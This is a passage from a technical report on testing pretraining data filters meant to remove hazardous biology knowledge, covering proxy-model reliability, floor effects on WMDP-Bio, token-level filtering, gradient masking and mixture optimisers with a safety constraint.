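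Low learning rates also reduced the variation between seeds, so an agent would need fewer repeat runs. Changing the batch size or the number of training tokens per parameter mattered much less. However, every run went through its data only once, and no target model was larger than 1 billion parameters.

The method has a drawback for research on hazardous knowledge, because a model trained at such a low learning rate learns so slowly that it would probably do no better than guessing on a biology exam. An agent could still compare filters by the model's loss on virology papers, but this would mostly measure how closely the remaining training text resembles those papers, which is not quite the same as how much a fully trained model would learn from that text.

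### When large models do better without a filter

Even well-chosen training settings can't prevent a reversal if large models benefit from different data than small models do. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found such a case for quality filters. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter, which required a few common English words, kept 50% of the tokens. The RefinedWeb filters kept 13%, and the full DCLM procedure kept 2%. They trained models of different sizes on each version, often for many passes over the same text, and measured the loss on three other collections of text.

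A model with 15 million parameters did better when trained on text from four of the five filters than on unfiltered text, and the gap showed no sign of closing even after 100 billion training tokens. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better with filtered text at first, but with enough training, unfiltered text gave better results than all five filters. Larger models reached this point earlier in training.

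The crossing point also depended on the amount of text available. The table shows when a 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook the best result with RefinedWeb's filters. The last two columns are rough estimates based on the number of passes.

| Size of the unfiltered sample | Passes through it before the crossing | Tokens processed | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | About 1 | 0.7 billion | 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
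| 2 billion tokens | About 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| 10 billion tokens | About 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

A sample 15 times larger therefore needed about 150 times as much computation. At 80 million parameters, the curves crossed for the smallest sample but not the largest.

One likely cause is that small models have little room to store what they learn, so useless patterns compete with useful ones. Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with a simple linear model that can represent only *r* patterns. If the data contains ρ patterns with strengths σ<sub>1</sub> ≥ σ<sub>2</sub> ≥ … ≥ σ<sub>ρ</sub>, the lowest possible error is

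σ<sub>*r*+1</sub>² + … + σ<sub>ρ</sub>² + noise.

A model that is too small has to leave out the weakest patterns, including useful ones if the junk is more prominent. Once *r* reaches ρ, the junk does no harm. Experiments with real language models fit this account. Web pages with their words in random order still show which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". Adding these pages hurt a 15-million-parameter model, but with enough training it usually helped a 330-million-parameter one.

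The other cause is a scarcity of filtered text, which limits how far the result applies. RefinedWeb's filters left about 87 million tokens of the smallest sample, so training on 100 billion tokens would repeat each one more than 1,000 times. The unfiltered sample would provide seven or eight times as much text. Most developers, by contrast, have more filtered text than they have the compute to train on. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl in their source collection, unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at around 10<sup>30</sup> operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. They expect filtering to remain important when compute is the bottleneck.

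Repetition alone can reverse the rankings between small and large models. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) mixed a scarce 100-million-token corpus with general web text and varied the number of passes through that corpus. With a mathematical corpus, 16 passes gave a lower loss than eight in a 50-million-parameter model. In a 520-million-parameter model, eight passes gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16, a very large difference, and used half as many training tokens. All 12 pairs of runs agreed, so the result was not noise.

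An advantage seen in small models can also shrink at larger sizes without reversing. Meng and colleagues had an agent use small models to find data recipes, but at the largest size they tested, these recipes no longer clearly beat the default data on loss.

### Choosing among ten filters

Suppose an agent has ten candidate filters and a proxy model with 80% decision accuracy. Ten filters make 45 pairs, so the proxy gets nine wrong on average. The chance that it finds the best filter depends on how the mistakes are distributed. A simple assumption, known as the Mallows model, is that each extra wrong pair makes a ranking less likely by the same factor φ. An average of nine wrong pairs then requires φ ≈ 0.57, and the chance that the best filter is among the proxy's top *k* is

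(1 − φ<sup>*k*</sup>) / (1 − φ<sup>10</sup>).

An agent that always took the filter the proxy ranked first would have a 43% chance of choosing the best one. The chance that the best filter is among the proxy's top three is 82%, and for the top five it is 94%.

The agent should therefore use the proxy to make a shortlist. By the estimates in the previous section, a 150-million-parameter run on 15 billion tokens takes about nine H100-hours, so testing all ten filters takes about 90. Training three 6.9-billion-parameter models on the shortlisted data would take about 47,000 H100-hours, compared with 156,000 for all ten. The proxy runs use so little of the total compute that the agent could easily run several seeds for each filter. More seeds would reduce the noise, but they would not correct the ranking where the better filter changes with model size. The 80% figure also comes from a target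 only eight times larger than the proxy, whereas the target here is 45 times larger.

Wang and Kanamori tested a shortlist of this kind. They trained models with 35, 50 and 80 million parameters at seven repetition counts, extrapolated the trend for each count, and kept the three counts that looked best for a larger model. For both medical papers and court opinions, the shortlist included the best of the seven counts at 200 and 520 million parameters. Keeping the three best counts at 80 million parameters, without extrapolating, gave worse results at 520 million. Extrapolation had not helped in DataDecide. It probably helped here because the best repetition count shifts steadily with model size, whereas differences between unrelated corpora may not.

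A shortlist still doesn't guarantee a good choice. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculated how bad a choice could be for a given level of agreement between a proxy and its target. For DataDecide's models with 150 million parameters or fewer, decision accuracy alone could never rule out a loss of more than one point. At 530 million parameters, the models' scores across all corpora and tests correlated at 0.977 with the target's. Even a correlation this high could not rule out choosing the worst corpus for every test, because it can arise simply from some tests being easier than others. Typical losses should be much smaller than these worst cases, but an agent should still report the regret on any large runs it has, as well as the correlation.

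### What should carry over to safety filters

The lessons about experimental method probably apply to safety. Variation between seeds hides small differences whatever the test measures, and the learning rate can affect a comparison of safety filters as easily as one of quality filters. Scores based on probabilities should also be more sensitive than right-or-wrong scores. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total probability a model assigns to all the answers to a question, right and wrong, may indicate how much it has read about the subject. This total could help show whether a filter has missed hazardous text.

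The 80% figure is less likely to apply to safety filters. DataDecide's corpora differ a great deal, while an agent tuning a safety filter may be comparing versions that treat only a few percent of documents differently. The effects of those versions on general ability would be much closer together, and so harder to rank with a small model. Their effects on hazardous knowledge could differ more, but DataDecide didn't measure that.

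Safety filters can still work on large models, even if the Bitter Lesson result means that these models need less help from quality filters to do well on ordinary tasks. A safety filter is meant to keep the model ignorant of something, and Rathi and Radford found that this effect grew with model size. The Bitter Lesson result is more relevant to the harmless text that a safety filter removes by mistake. When text is scarce, losing it may hurt a large model more than a small one, so a small experiment could lead researchers to underestimate the harm from an aggressive filter. Large models can also learn from shuffled pages, so they may learn from hazardous documents that a filter misses because the text is garbled or badly formatted.

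An agent could check how well small models predict hazardous knowledge in large ones without training any models itself. Magnusson and colleagues released their models, so the agent could measure each model's loss on virology papers and see whether the small models rank the 25 corpora in the same order as the large ones. This would be only a partial test, because the corpora differ in how much biology they happen to contain, not in whether someone removed the dangerous parts.

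## Why do small models show no effect on tests of hazardous knowledge?

A filter can only remove knowledge that a model would otherwise have learned. A small model trained on ordinary web text learns so little about dangerous biology that it guesses at almost every question in WMDP-Bio. It scores about 25% whether or not its training data was filtered, so researchers can't use the score to tell a perfect filter from a useless one. This floor effect is a serious obstacle to testing safety filters with little compute. Researchers work around it by using more sensitive measures or by filtering a harmless subject that small models do learn, but neither approach directly measures a model's ability to help with a weapon.

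### How small a difference can WMDP-Bio detect?

WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions. Suppose an unfiltered small model scores 27% and its filtered twin scores 25%. If the two models' answers are independent, the standard error of the gap between scores *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> on *n* questions is

√[(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)) / *n*] = √[(0.197 + 0.188) / 1,273] ≈ 1.7 points.

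The gap is about 1.2 standard errors, so a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the filter did nothing.

Researchers often plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, which requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors. The number of questions per model is then

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)) / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)².

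| Unfiltered score | Filtered score | Gap in standard errors, with 1,273 questions | Questions needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 25% | 1.2 | 7,500 |
| 30% | 25% | 2.8 | 1,250 |
| 35% | 25% | 5.5 | 330 |
| 50% | 25% | 13.5 | 55 |

The table assumes that the filter removes all of the model's hazardous knowledge. If a model scores 27% and guesses whenever it hasn't learned the answer, it has learned the answers to only about 34 questions. Anthropic's filter removed a third of such knowledge when it lowered a score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Removing a third of the knowledge of a model that scores 27% would lower its score by less than a point, and detecting that would take about 70,000 questions.

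*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that when two models answer the same questions, researchers analyse the difference on each question instead of comparing the two totals. Some questions are hard for both models, and a paired comparison cancels this shared variation. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' right and wrong answers, pairing multiplies the number of questions needed by about 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 would cut 7,500 questions to about 3,800. Pairing helps least when both models score near chance, because two models that guess independently have a correlation of about zero.

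Reducing the noise from guessing may help more. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, and that averaging it out lets controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller. On a multiple-choice test, an agent could ask each question with the answers in all 24 orders. A model that always picks "B" would then get exactly a quarter of the marks on every question, rather than full marks on some and none on others by luck. This takes 24 times as much testing, but testing uses little compute compared with training. The agent would still need to train with several seeds, because reordering the answers doesn't remove the variation between training runs.

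### Medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine because they lacked the compute to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. Although medicine is common on the web and has established exams, models smaller than 1.8 billion parameters did too badly on medical multiple-choice tests to show whether filtering had worked. Even 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly when trained on FineWeb, a general web corpus, so Rathi and Radford switched to its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, to give the models enough biomedical text.

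The measure for the smaller models was loss on medical papers from PubMed, biology papers from bioRxiv, and papers on other subjects. A good filter raises the loss on the medical papers without changing it on the others.

Most safety filters keep or delete whole documents. For medicine, this wastes non-medical text, because about 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token, and only half the tokens in documents classified as medical were medical. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens in two ways. With loss masking, a medical token stays in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never gets it as input.

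To get word-level labels for training a token classifier, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of content. One language model described each feature of an existing autoencoder, and another picked out about 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded unusually strongly. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would count, not just "catheter". Running the autoencoder on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained a much smaller classifier on a sample of its labels.

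### How to read a compute slowdown of 7,000

To express a difference in loss as a compute slowdown, Rathi and Radford trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted their loss against compute. If the unfiltered models follow a power law, *L* = *aC*<sup>−α</sup>, and the filtered and unfiltered models have losses *L*<sub>f</sub> and *L*<sub>u</sub> at the same compute, then

compute slowdown = (*L*<sub>f</sub> / *L*<sub>u</sub>)<sup>1/α</sup>.

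Modest increases in loss can produce very large slowdowns. With α = 0.1, for example, a 25% higher loss gives a slowdown of about 9×, and a 50% higher loss gives about 58×.

The slowdown of about 7,000 at 1.8 billion parameters was for token removal. Document filtering gave only about 30. It is easier to picture these figures as model sizes. At a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the equivalent unfiltered models have about

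1.8 billion / √7,000 ≈ 22 million parameters, and

1.8 billion / √30 ≈ 330 million parameters.

Anthropic and EleutherAI both filtered whole documents, so the smaller slowdown is probably the better guide to filters like theirs.

Both slowdowns grew with model size, so an agent that compared the two methods on the smallest models would have underestimated their effects. It would still have chosen token filtering, which did better at every size. Loss measurements on models of up to 521 million parameters also showed that starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, which is further evidence against testing removal on an existing checkpoint.

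Rathi and Radford were able to use real tests on the largest models. They first trained these models on 122,000 multiple-choice examples, which raised accuracy on similar questions from 23% to 66%. Evidently, a model can score at chance because it hasn't learned to answer multiple-choice questions, regardless of what it knows about the subject. After this training, the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on other sciences or the humanities.

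The researchers also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer, and one token-filtered model blamed botulism on bullying, peer pressure and social media. Document filtering reduced correct answers by less, although it had also brought the exam scores close to chance. A model that fails an exam may therefore still give some useful answers.

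### Confining biology to a removable part of the network

Igor Shilov and colleagues also relied on loss in *Beyond Data Filtering*, because their models were too small for meaningful results on WMDP. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), keeps the unwanted text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to a small set of parameters. Text labelled as biology updates only these parameters. For some text labelled as harmless, the researchers switch these parameters off, so the model learns to work without them. The rest of the text trains the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

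SGTM is attractive because it can tolerate missed documents. Once the reserved parameters specialise in the unwanted subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to update them too. In the experiment on English and Spanish stories, the researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on data that included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% as many. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

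For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. To convert losses into compute, they fitted a curve to unfiltered models with 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to match each result.

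| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A 95% reduction is a 20-fold compute slowdown, and a 99% reduction is a 100-fold slowdown. The negative figures mean the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one, because they spent more of their training on those subjects. The SGTM result for biology is less certain than the others because it corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 25 million parameters, which is smaller than any used to fit the curve.

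The strict filter removed hardly any more biology than the weak one but did far more damage to related subjects, which is the most useful result for someone choosing a filter. By the scaling used in the earlier cost estimates, each of these runs would take about four H100-hours, so an agent could make many such comparisons. Shilov and colleagues warn that their experiments on small models can't rule out that a large model would learn a lot from the few biology passages a weak filter misses.

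### Does the effect keep growing with scale?

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the loss experiments to models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They removed papers on subjects such as virology but kept general scientific papers, so a higher loss on virology would reflect missing knowledge rather than unfamiliarity with the format. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. Brief fine-tuning on virology also restored less of the lost performance in larger models.

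Their compute ratio is the fraction of its training that an unfiltered model had completed when it reached the filtered model's loss. This resembles the inverse of a compute slowdown, but the numbers aren't directly comparable because Rathi and Radford used separate models of different sizes instead of one model at different stages of training.

As models grow, the gap widens and filtering takes away a larger share of what they would have learned. But Roland and colleagues point out that larger filtered models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller filtered ones, so a developer can't assume that a large filtered model performs as poorly on those subjects as a small one.

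Protein models show the floor effect in a task closer to laboratory work. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removing viral proteins from the training data raised the loss on them at every model size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. But it significantly reduced the ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters. The small models had little of this ability to lose. From the smallest size to the largest, the rank correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it.

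Here the filter's effect appeared in the loss before it appeared in the practical test, but the average would be of little use to a developer worried about pandemic flu, because results differed greatly between viruses. At 3 billion parameters, the correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza.

The trend could also reverse in models larger than any of these. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn dangerous skills from the few examples that filtering misses, or from material it finds with a search tool.

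### When a high loss is misleading

A model can have a high loss on a subject and still know a lot about it. Rathi and Radford applied RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal representation of a subject, to an unfiltered model. Its loss on medical text rose to 10.73, about three times that of a model trained with token removal. Yet at 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed 13 times fewer fine-tuning tokens than the token-removal model to reach the unfiltered model's original loss. An agent told to maximise loss on medical text would have chosen RMU, although most of the knowledge was probably still in the model.

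Token filtering can also inflate the loss in a trivial way. If a model has never been trained to produce the word "catheter", it will give the word a very low probability even where the context makes it obvious. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by training a simple adjustment to the overall probability of each token before measuring the loss. They also checked whether a few extremely unlikely tokens accounted for the high average, and found that the loss had risen moderately across many tokens. An agent could easily include both checks in every trial.

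Neither check shows whether the model has lost the facts that matter for safety. A filter could make the model worse at predicting a virology paper's jargon but leave it able to state the one crucial step.

### Shortcuts in multiple-choice questions

A model can score above 25%, the level expected from guessing, without knowing the facts that the exam questions test. EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP-Bio right, while *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) put the figure at 42%. If two small models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, had both learned this trick, both would score well above chance, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the filter had failed.

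The same study tested Gemma 2B, a small open-weight model, with the answer choices in every possible order. The model got 172 questions right in all 24 orders, but it got 39 of those right in every order even with the question removed. It also tended to choose "All of the above" wherever that option appeared, and that option is usually correct in WMDP-Bio.

EleutherAI built the robust version using three larger models, which scored between 50% and 55% when given only the answer choices. The researchers dropped the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly this way, leaving 868.

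Models can still guess the answers to some of the remaining questions from the choices. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.67% of all the questions (about 696) right when it saw only the choices. Subtracting the 405 dropped questions leaves 291, which is 34% of the robust version. EleutherAI's strongly filtered model scored 35.4% on the robust version with the full questions visible. Much of its margin above the 25% expected by chance may therefore come from guessing based on the choices, although a 6.9-billion-parameter model is probably worse at this than one ten times larger.

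However, answering from the choices alone can take real knowledge, since a model may infer the question and then answer it. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues that success without the question doesn't by itself show that a test is flawed. *BenchMarker* (2026) flags a question only if models can answer it from the choices alone but infer a question that doesn't match the real one.

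EleutherAI's results suggest that many of the dropped questions did test biology. The strong filter lowered accuracy on them from 73.3% to 49.1%, a much larger fall than on the robust questions. If models could answer them without knowing any biology, filtering should have made little difference. An agent should therefore report accuracy on both the dropped and the robust questions.

### Cloze questions and the probability of the right answer

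The cloze version avoids some of these shortcuts by not showing the model the choices, so the model can't compare them. The model also doesn't have to know how to pick a letter. The researchers compute the average log probability per token of each answer and count the answer with the highest average as the model's choice. EleutherAI dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "All of the above" as an option, which left 1,076.

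Cloze scoring separated EleutherAI's models more clearly. The gap between the unfiltered model and the strongly filtered one was about six standard errors on the cloze version and just over three on the robust version, if the scores are treated as unpaired. But the unfiltered model scored only 36.3% on the cloze version, so a much smaller model would probably still be at the floor. A model that has learned a fact can also get the question wrong because it would have worded the answer differently.

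The probability a model gives the right answer can change before the model's choice does, which is why measuring it made small models more informative in DataDecide. *Bergson* (2026) gives an example with hazardous knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned EleutherAI's strongly filtered model on a mixture of mainly hazardous papers and estimated how much each token contributed to its performance on the robust questions. When they retrained the model without the most influential 10% of tokens, the loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random. A rise of 0.062 would lower a probability of 35% to about 33%, which a test that scores 868 answers as right or wrong could easily miss.

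That model had about 7 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't establish that a 100-million-parameter model would show the same difference. Shortcuts can also affect probabilities. For example, a model that favours long answers will give the right answer a higher probability whenever that answer is the longest.

### Raising the model above the floor

Larger proxies avoid the problem more directly, but size alone isn't enough, since Rathi and Radford also needed an educational corpus and EleutherAI added extra science. Training a 1.8-billion-parameter model still takes less than 2% of the compute of one of EleutherAI's runs. An agent could use loss to compare dozens of filters on small models, then give exams to larger models trained with the best few filters.

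Adding more text on the subject would help a smaller model learn enough for an exam, but it would also change what the experiment tests. The filter would have more documents to remove and would probably miss more of them. The result might not apply to a corpus where such documents are rare.

Stand-in subjects have a similar weakness. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that biology's 3.7% share of their data is probably larger than the share of hazardous text in a real corpus. One experiment by Roland and colleagues was closer to a real corpus, with each restricted subject making up only about 0.25% of the training text. An agent that developed a filter for medicine could reasonably reuse the method for virology, but it would have to choose a new threshold.

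Practical ability is the hardest thing to measure with a small model. EleutherAI notes that WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge and that helping with a biological weapon may also require interpreting images and using tools. Small models can't do much of this whatever their training data contains, so a model would have to be even more capable for filtering to show an effect on a practical test than on an exam. A large model might also make up for missing knowledge by looking it up. EleutherAI's filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a paper's abstract that contained the answer.

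## Can automated data-mixture methods be given a safety objective?

Developers already use software called data-mixture optimisers to choose the proportion of each kind of text in a model's training data. These optimisers train small models on different proportions and predict which would give a large model the best general performance, which is normally the only goal. A developer could also require the model to stay bad at predicting hazardous text, although nobody appears to have published such a method for hazardous knowledge in pretraining. The main difficulty is that these optimisers set proportions for large groups of documents, whereas a safety filter has to remove a small number of documents scattered across many groups.

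### From DoReMi to CLIMB

DoReMi, introduced in 2023, uses small models to set each source's share of a large model's training data. It trains a reference model on the default mixture, then trains a second small model and keeps raising the share of any source where that model's loss is well above the reference model's. The large model trains on the average of those shares. In the main experiment, two models with 280 million parameters set the shares for one with 8 billion, using 8% as much computation as training the large model. A model of the same size trained on the default mixture needed 2.6 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who adds a source or changes the model has to repeat the whole procedure.

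Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, used many short runs instead:

1. Sample 512 random mixtures of 17 sources, centred on the amount of text available from each source.
2. Train a model with about 1 million parameters on each mixture, for 1 billion tokens.
3. Fit a regression that predicts a model's loss on web text from its mixture. The best one used LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees.
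4. Predict the loss for a huge number of new mixtures, which takes seconds, and average the best 100.

Together, the 512 runs took about 2% of the compute used to train one 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens. For 64 models of that size, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, fitted a formula instead of decision trees. If *p*<sub>j</sub> is the share of source *j*, the loss on validation text *i* is

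*L*<sub>i</sub> = *c*<sub>i</sub> + *k*<sub>i</sub> exp(Σ<sub>j</sub> *t*<sub>ij</sub> *p*<sub>j</sub>).

The constant *c*<sub>i</sub> is the loss that no change of mixture can remove. A negative *t*<sub>ij</sub> means that source *j* helps the model predict text *i*. With a mixture chosen this way, a 1-billion-parameter model did about as well as one trained for 48% more steps on the default mixture.

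These methods need text that is already divided into groups. *CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) created the groups automatically. It converted each document into a vector that represents its meaning, sorted the vectors into 1,000 clusters, discarded the clusters with low quality scores, and merged the remaining 240 into about 20. The search trained 64 small models, then 32, then 16, and used a regression after each round to pick promising mixtures for the next. On six reasoning tests, the resulting 1-billion-parameter model averaged 60.4%, compared with 59.4% for RegMix and 57.9% for random selection.

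### What the 2026 methods add

Earlier methods differed in how many small models they trained, how large those models were and which regression they fitted. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) tested these choices in *Olmix* while preparing the data for Olmo 3. Models with at least 15 million parameters ranked mixtures much as a 1-billion-parameter model did, with a correlation of about 0.9, compared with only 0.73 for models with 1 million parameters. RegMix's models, despite their label, were closer to 15 million parameters. About 3(*m* + 1) small-model runs were enough for *m* groups of text. The formula from *Data Mixing Laws* gave the best mixtures, and fitting it separately to each of 52 tasks worked better than fitting it to their average.

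The runs take little compute. With 24 topics, Olmix needs 75 runs, each training a 30-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens. By the scaling used for the earlier compute estimates, each run takes about 0.4 H100-hours and the full set takes about 28 H100-hours.

Other successors refine the prediction. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) adds model size to the formula and tests its mixtures on models with up to 55 billion parameters, of which about 1.2 billion are active for each token. The differences between good methods can be small. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports an average score of 48.50% for its method and 48.22% for RegMix. On a corpus already balanced with CLIMB, Meng and colleagues got a higher loss with RegMix than with random sampling. For safety, choosing the objective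 probably matters more than choosing among these optimisers.

### Has anyone optimised a mixture for safety?

No published method appears to optimise a pretraining mixture to reduce hazardous knowledge or toxicity. Chen, Miao and colleagues note in their survey that narrow or biased sources may complicate later safety training, but the objectives they describe are ordinary validation loss and task scores. The 4chan experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues comes close for toxicity, but they set the forum's share by hand instead of fitting a model to predict the best share.

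Optimisers can already handle several objectives at once. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes AutoMixer, which chooses a mixture after predicting a separate score for each of several groups of abilities, none of which concerns safety.

The closest safety example comes from post-training. *AutoMixAlign* (2025) balances a helpfulness dataset against a harmlessness dataset during preference training. Its automatic weighting did about as well as weighting the two datasets equally. Another simple baseline, which did not use equal weighting, cut the score on a helpfulness test from 15.5 to 6.9. All of these mixtures scored at least 99.9% on the toxicity test, so the test could not show whether one was safer than another.

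Agents that curate post-training data face similar trade-offs. In one test in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent raised a model's programming score by 6.9 points while its mathematics score fell by 4.4. Hazardous knowledge differs from programming and mathematics because the developer wants the model's score on it to fall.

### Writing safety as a constraint

The safety version needs one regression for the loss on the retain domain and another for the loss on the forget domain. The optimiser then has to

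minimise *L*<sub>retain</sub>(*p*)

subject to *L*<sub>forget</sub>(*p*) ≥ τ, with every *p*<sub>j</sub> ≥ 0 and all shares adding up to 1.

The developer could set the limit τ from a target compute slowdown. By the earlier power-law formula, a slowdown of *S* requires τ = *S*<sup>α</sup> × *L*<sub>unfiltered</sub>. With α = 0.1, a 30× slowdown requires a forget loss about 40% above the unfiltered model's. The developer has to recalculate τ for each model size, since larger models have lower losses on almost everything.

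Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a corpus has three clusters: general web pages, ordinary biology, and microbiology, which contains most of the hazardous text. Supply limits biology and microbiology to 10% of the mixture each. If *b* and *m* are their shares, the small runs might give

*L*<sub>retain</sub> = 2 + exp(−2*b* − *m*)

*L*<sub>forget</sub> = 2 + 1.2 exp(−2*b* − 12*m*).

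Both clusters help the model predict the retain text, but microbiology has by far the larger effect on the forget text. If the developer wants a forget loss of at least 2.7, the second equation requires

2*b* + 12*m* ≤ −ln(0.7 / 1.2) ≈ 0.54.

The best choice is to keep biology at 10%, which leaves room for 2.8% microbiology. Repeating the calculation for other limits gives the trade-off curve.

| Minimum forget loss | Web | Biology | Microbiology | Retain loss |
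|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the result is 2.30) | 80% | 10% | 10% | 2.74 |
| 2.50 | 84.4% | 10% | 5.6% | 2.77 |
| 2.70 | 87.2% | 10% | 2.8% | 2.80 |
| 2.98 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 2.82 |
| 3.10 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% | 2.92 |
| 3.20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.00 |

Removing microbiology raises the forget loss by 0.69 and the retain loss by only 0.08. After that, the optimiser can raise the forget loss only by removing ordinary biology, which adds 0.22 to the forget loss and 0.18 to the retain loss. A sensible developer would stop before removing ordinary biology, at a forget loss of 2.98.

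A developer could instead minimise a single score that combines the two goals, *L*<sub>retain</sub> − λ*L*<sub>forget</sub>, but the resulting mixture would be very sensitive to λ. In this example, the best mixture contains all the available biology if λ is slightly below 0.83 and none if it is slightly above. A limit on the forget loss is easier to choose, and adjusting it changes the mixture gradually.

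If there are several hazardous subjects, each should have its own limit. Otherwise a very high loss on nerve agents could make up for a low loss on viruses. Separate limits also keep the problem easy to solve, because this formula turns each one into a linear inequality like the one above.

### Hazardous text outside the hazardous cluster

Setting the microbiology share to zero is a crude filter. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1% of the microbiology text is hazardous, along with 0.1% of the biology and 0.02% of the web text. In a run of 500 billion tokens, the original mixture contains 630 million hazardous tokens. Dropping the microbiology cluster removes 500 million of them, together with 49.5 billion harmless ones. The web text that replaces it adds 10 million hazardous tokens, which leaves 140 million, or 22% of the original amount. Earlier experiments showed that even a few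 missed documents can weaken a filter considerably.

This problem could easily go undetected in the small runs. 3 billion tokens of the same mixture would include only 840,000 hazardous tokens, which may be too few to affect a small model's loss. The large model would be trained on about 170 times as many. A mixture could therefore meet the limit in every small run but not in the large one.

DoReMi's results show that reducing a source's share of the training mixture does not necessarily make a model worse at predicting that source. DoReMi cut PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical papers, from 10.7% of the mixture to 0.5%. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture still predicted all 22 sources in the corpus, including PubMed Central, better than a model trained on the default mixture.

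### Predictions near zero

A filter tries to bring the share of hazardous text close to zero, where the regressions are least reliable. Ye and colleagues rejected power laws because they predict an infinite loss when a source's share reaches zero. Real losses stay finite because the model learns something from other sources. AutoScale, another method described in the survey, allows for this by giving each source a head start:

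*L*<sub>i</sub> ≈ (*N*<sub>0</sub> + *p*<sub>i</sub>*N*)<sup>−γ</sup> + constant,

where *N* is the total number of training tokens and *N*<sub>0</sub> is the amount of text on the subject that the other sources are worth.

The next table compares three invented curves for the part of the forget loss that depends on the mixture. The curves agree when the hazardous cluster makes up 10% or 1% of the mixture.

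| Formula | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, as in *Data Mixing Laws* | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Power law with a head start | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Simple power law | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.79 | Infinite |

If the small runs cover only shares of 1% or more, they can't show which formula is right. An optimiser using the exponential would predict that removing the last 1% barely matters, while one using the simple power law would predict that complete removal satisfies any limit. The evidence on missed documents suggests that the curve is steep near zero. Olmix found that the exponential fits best, but that may not apply here because it tested ordinary tasks and mixtures.

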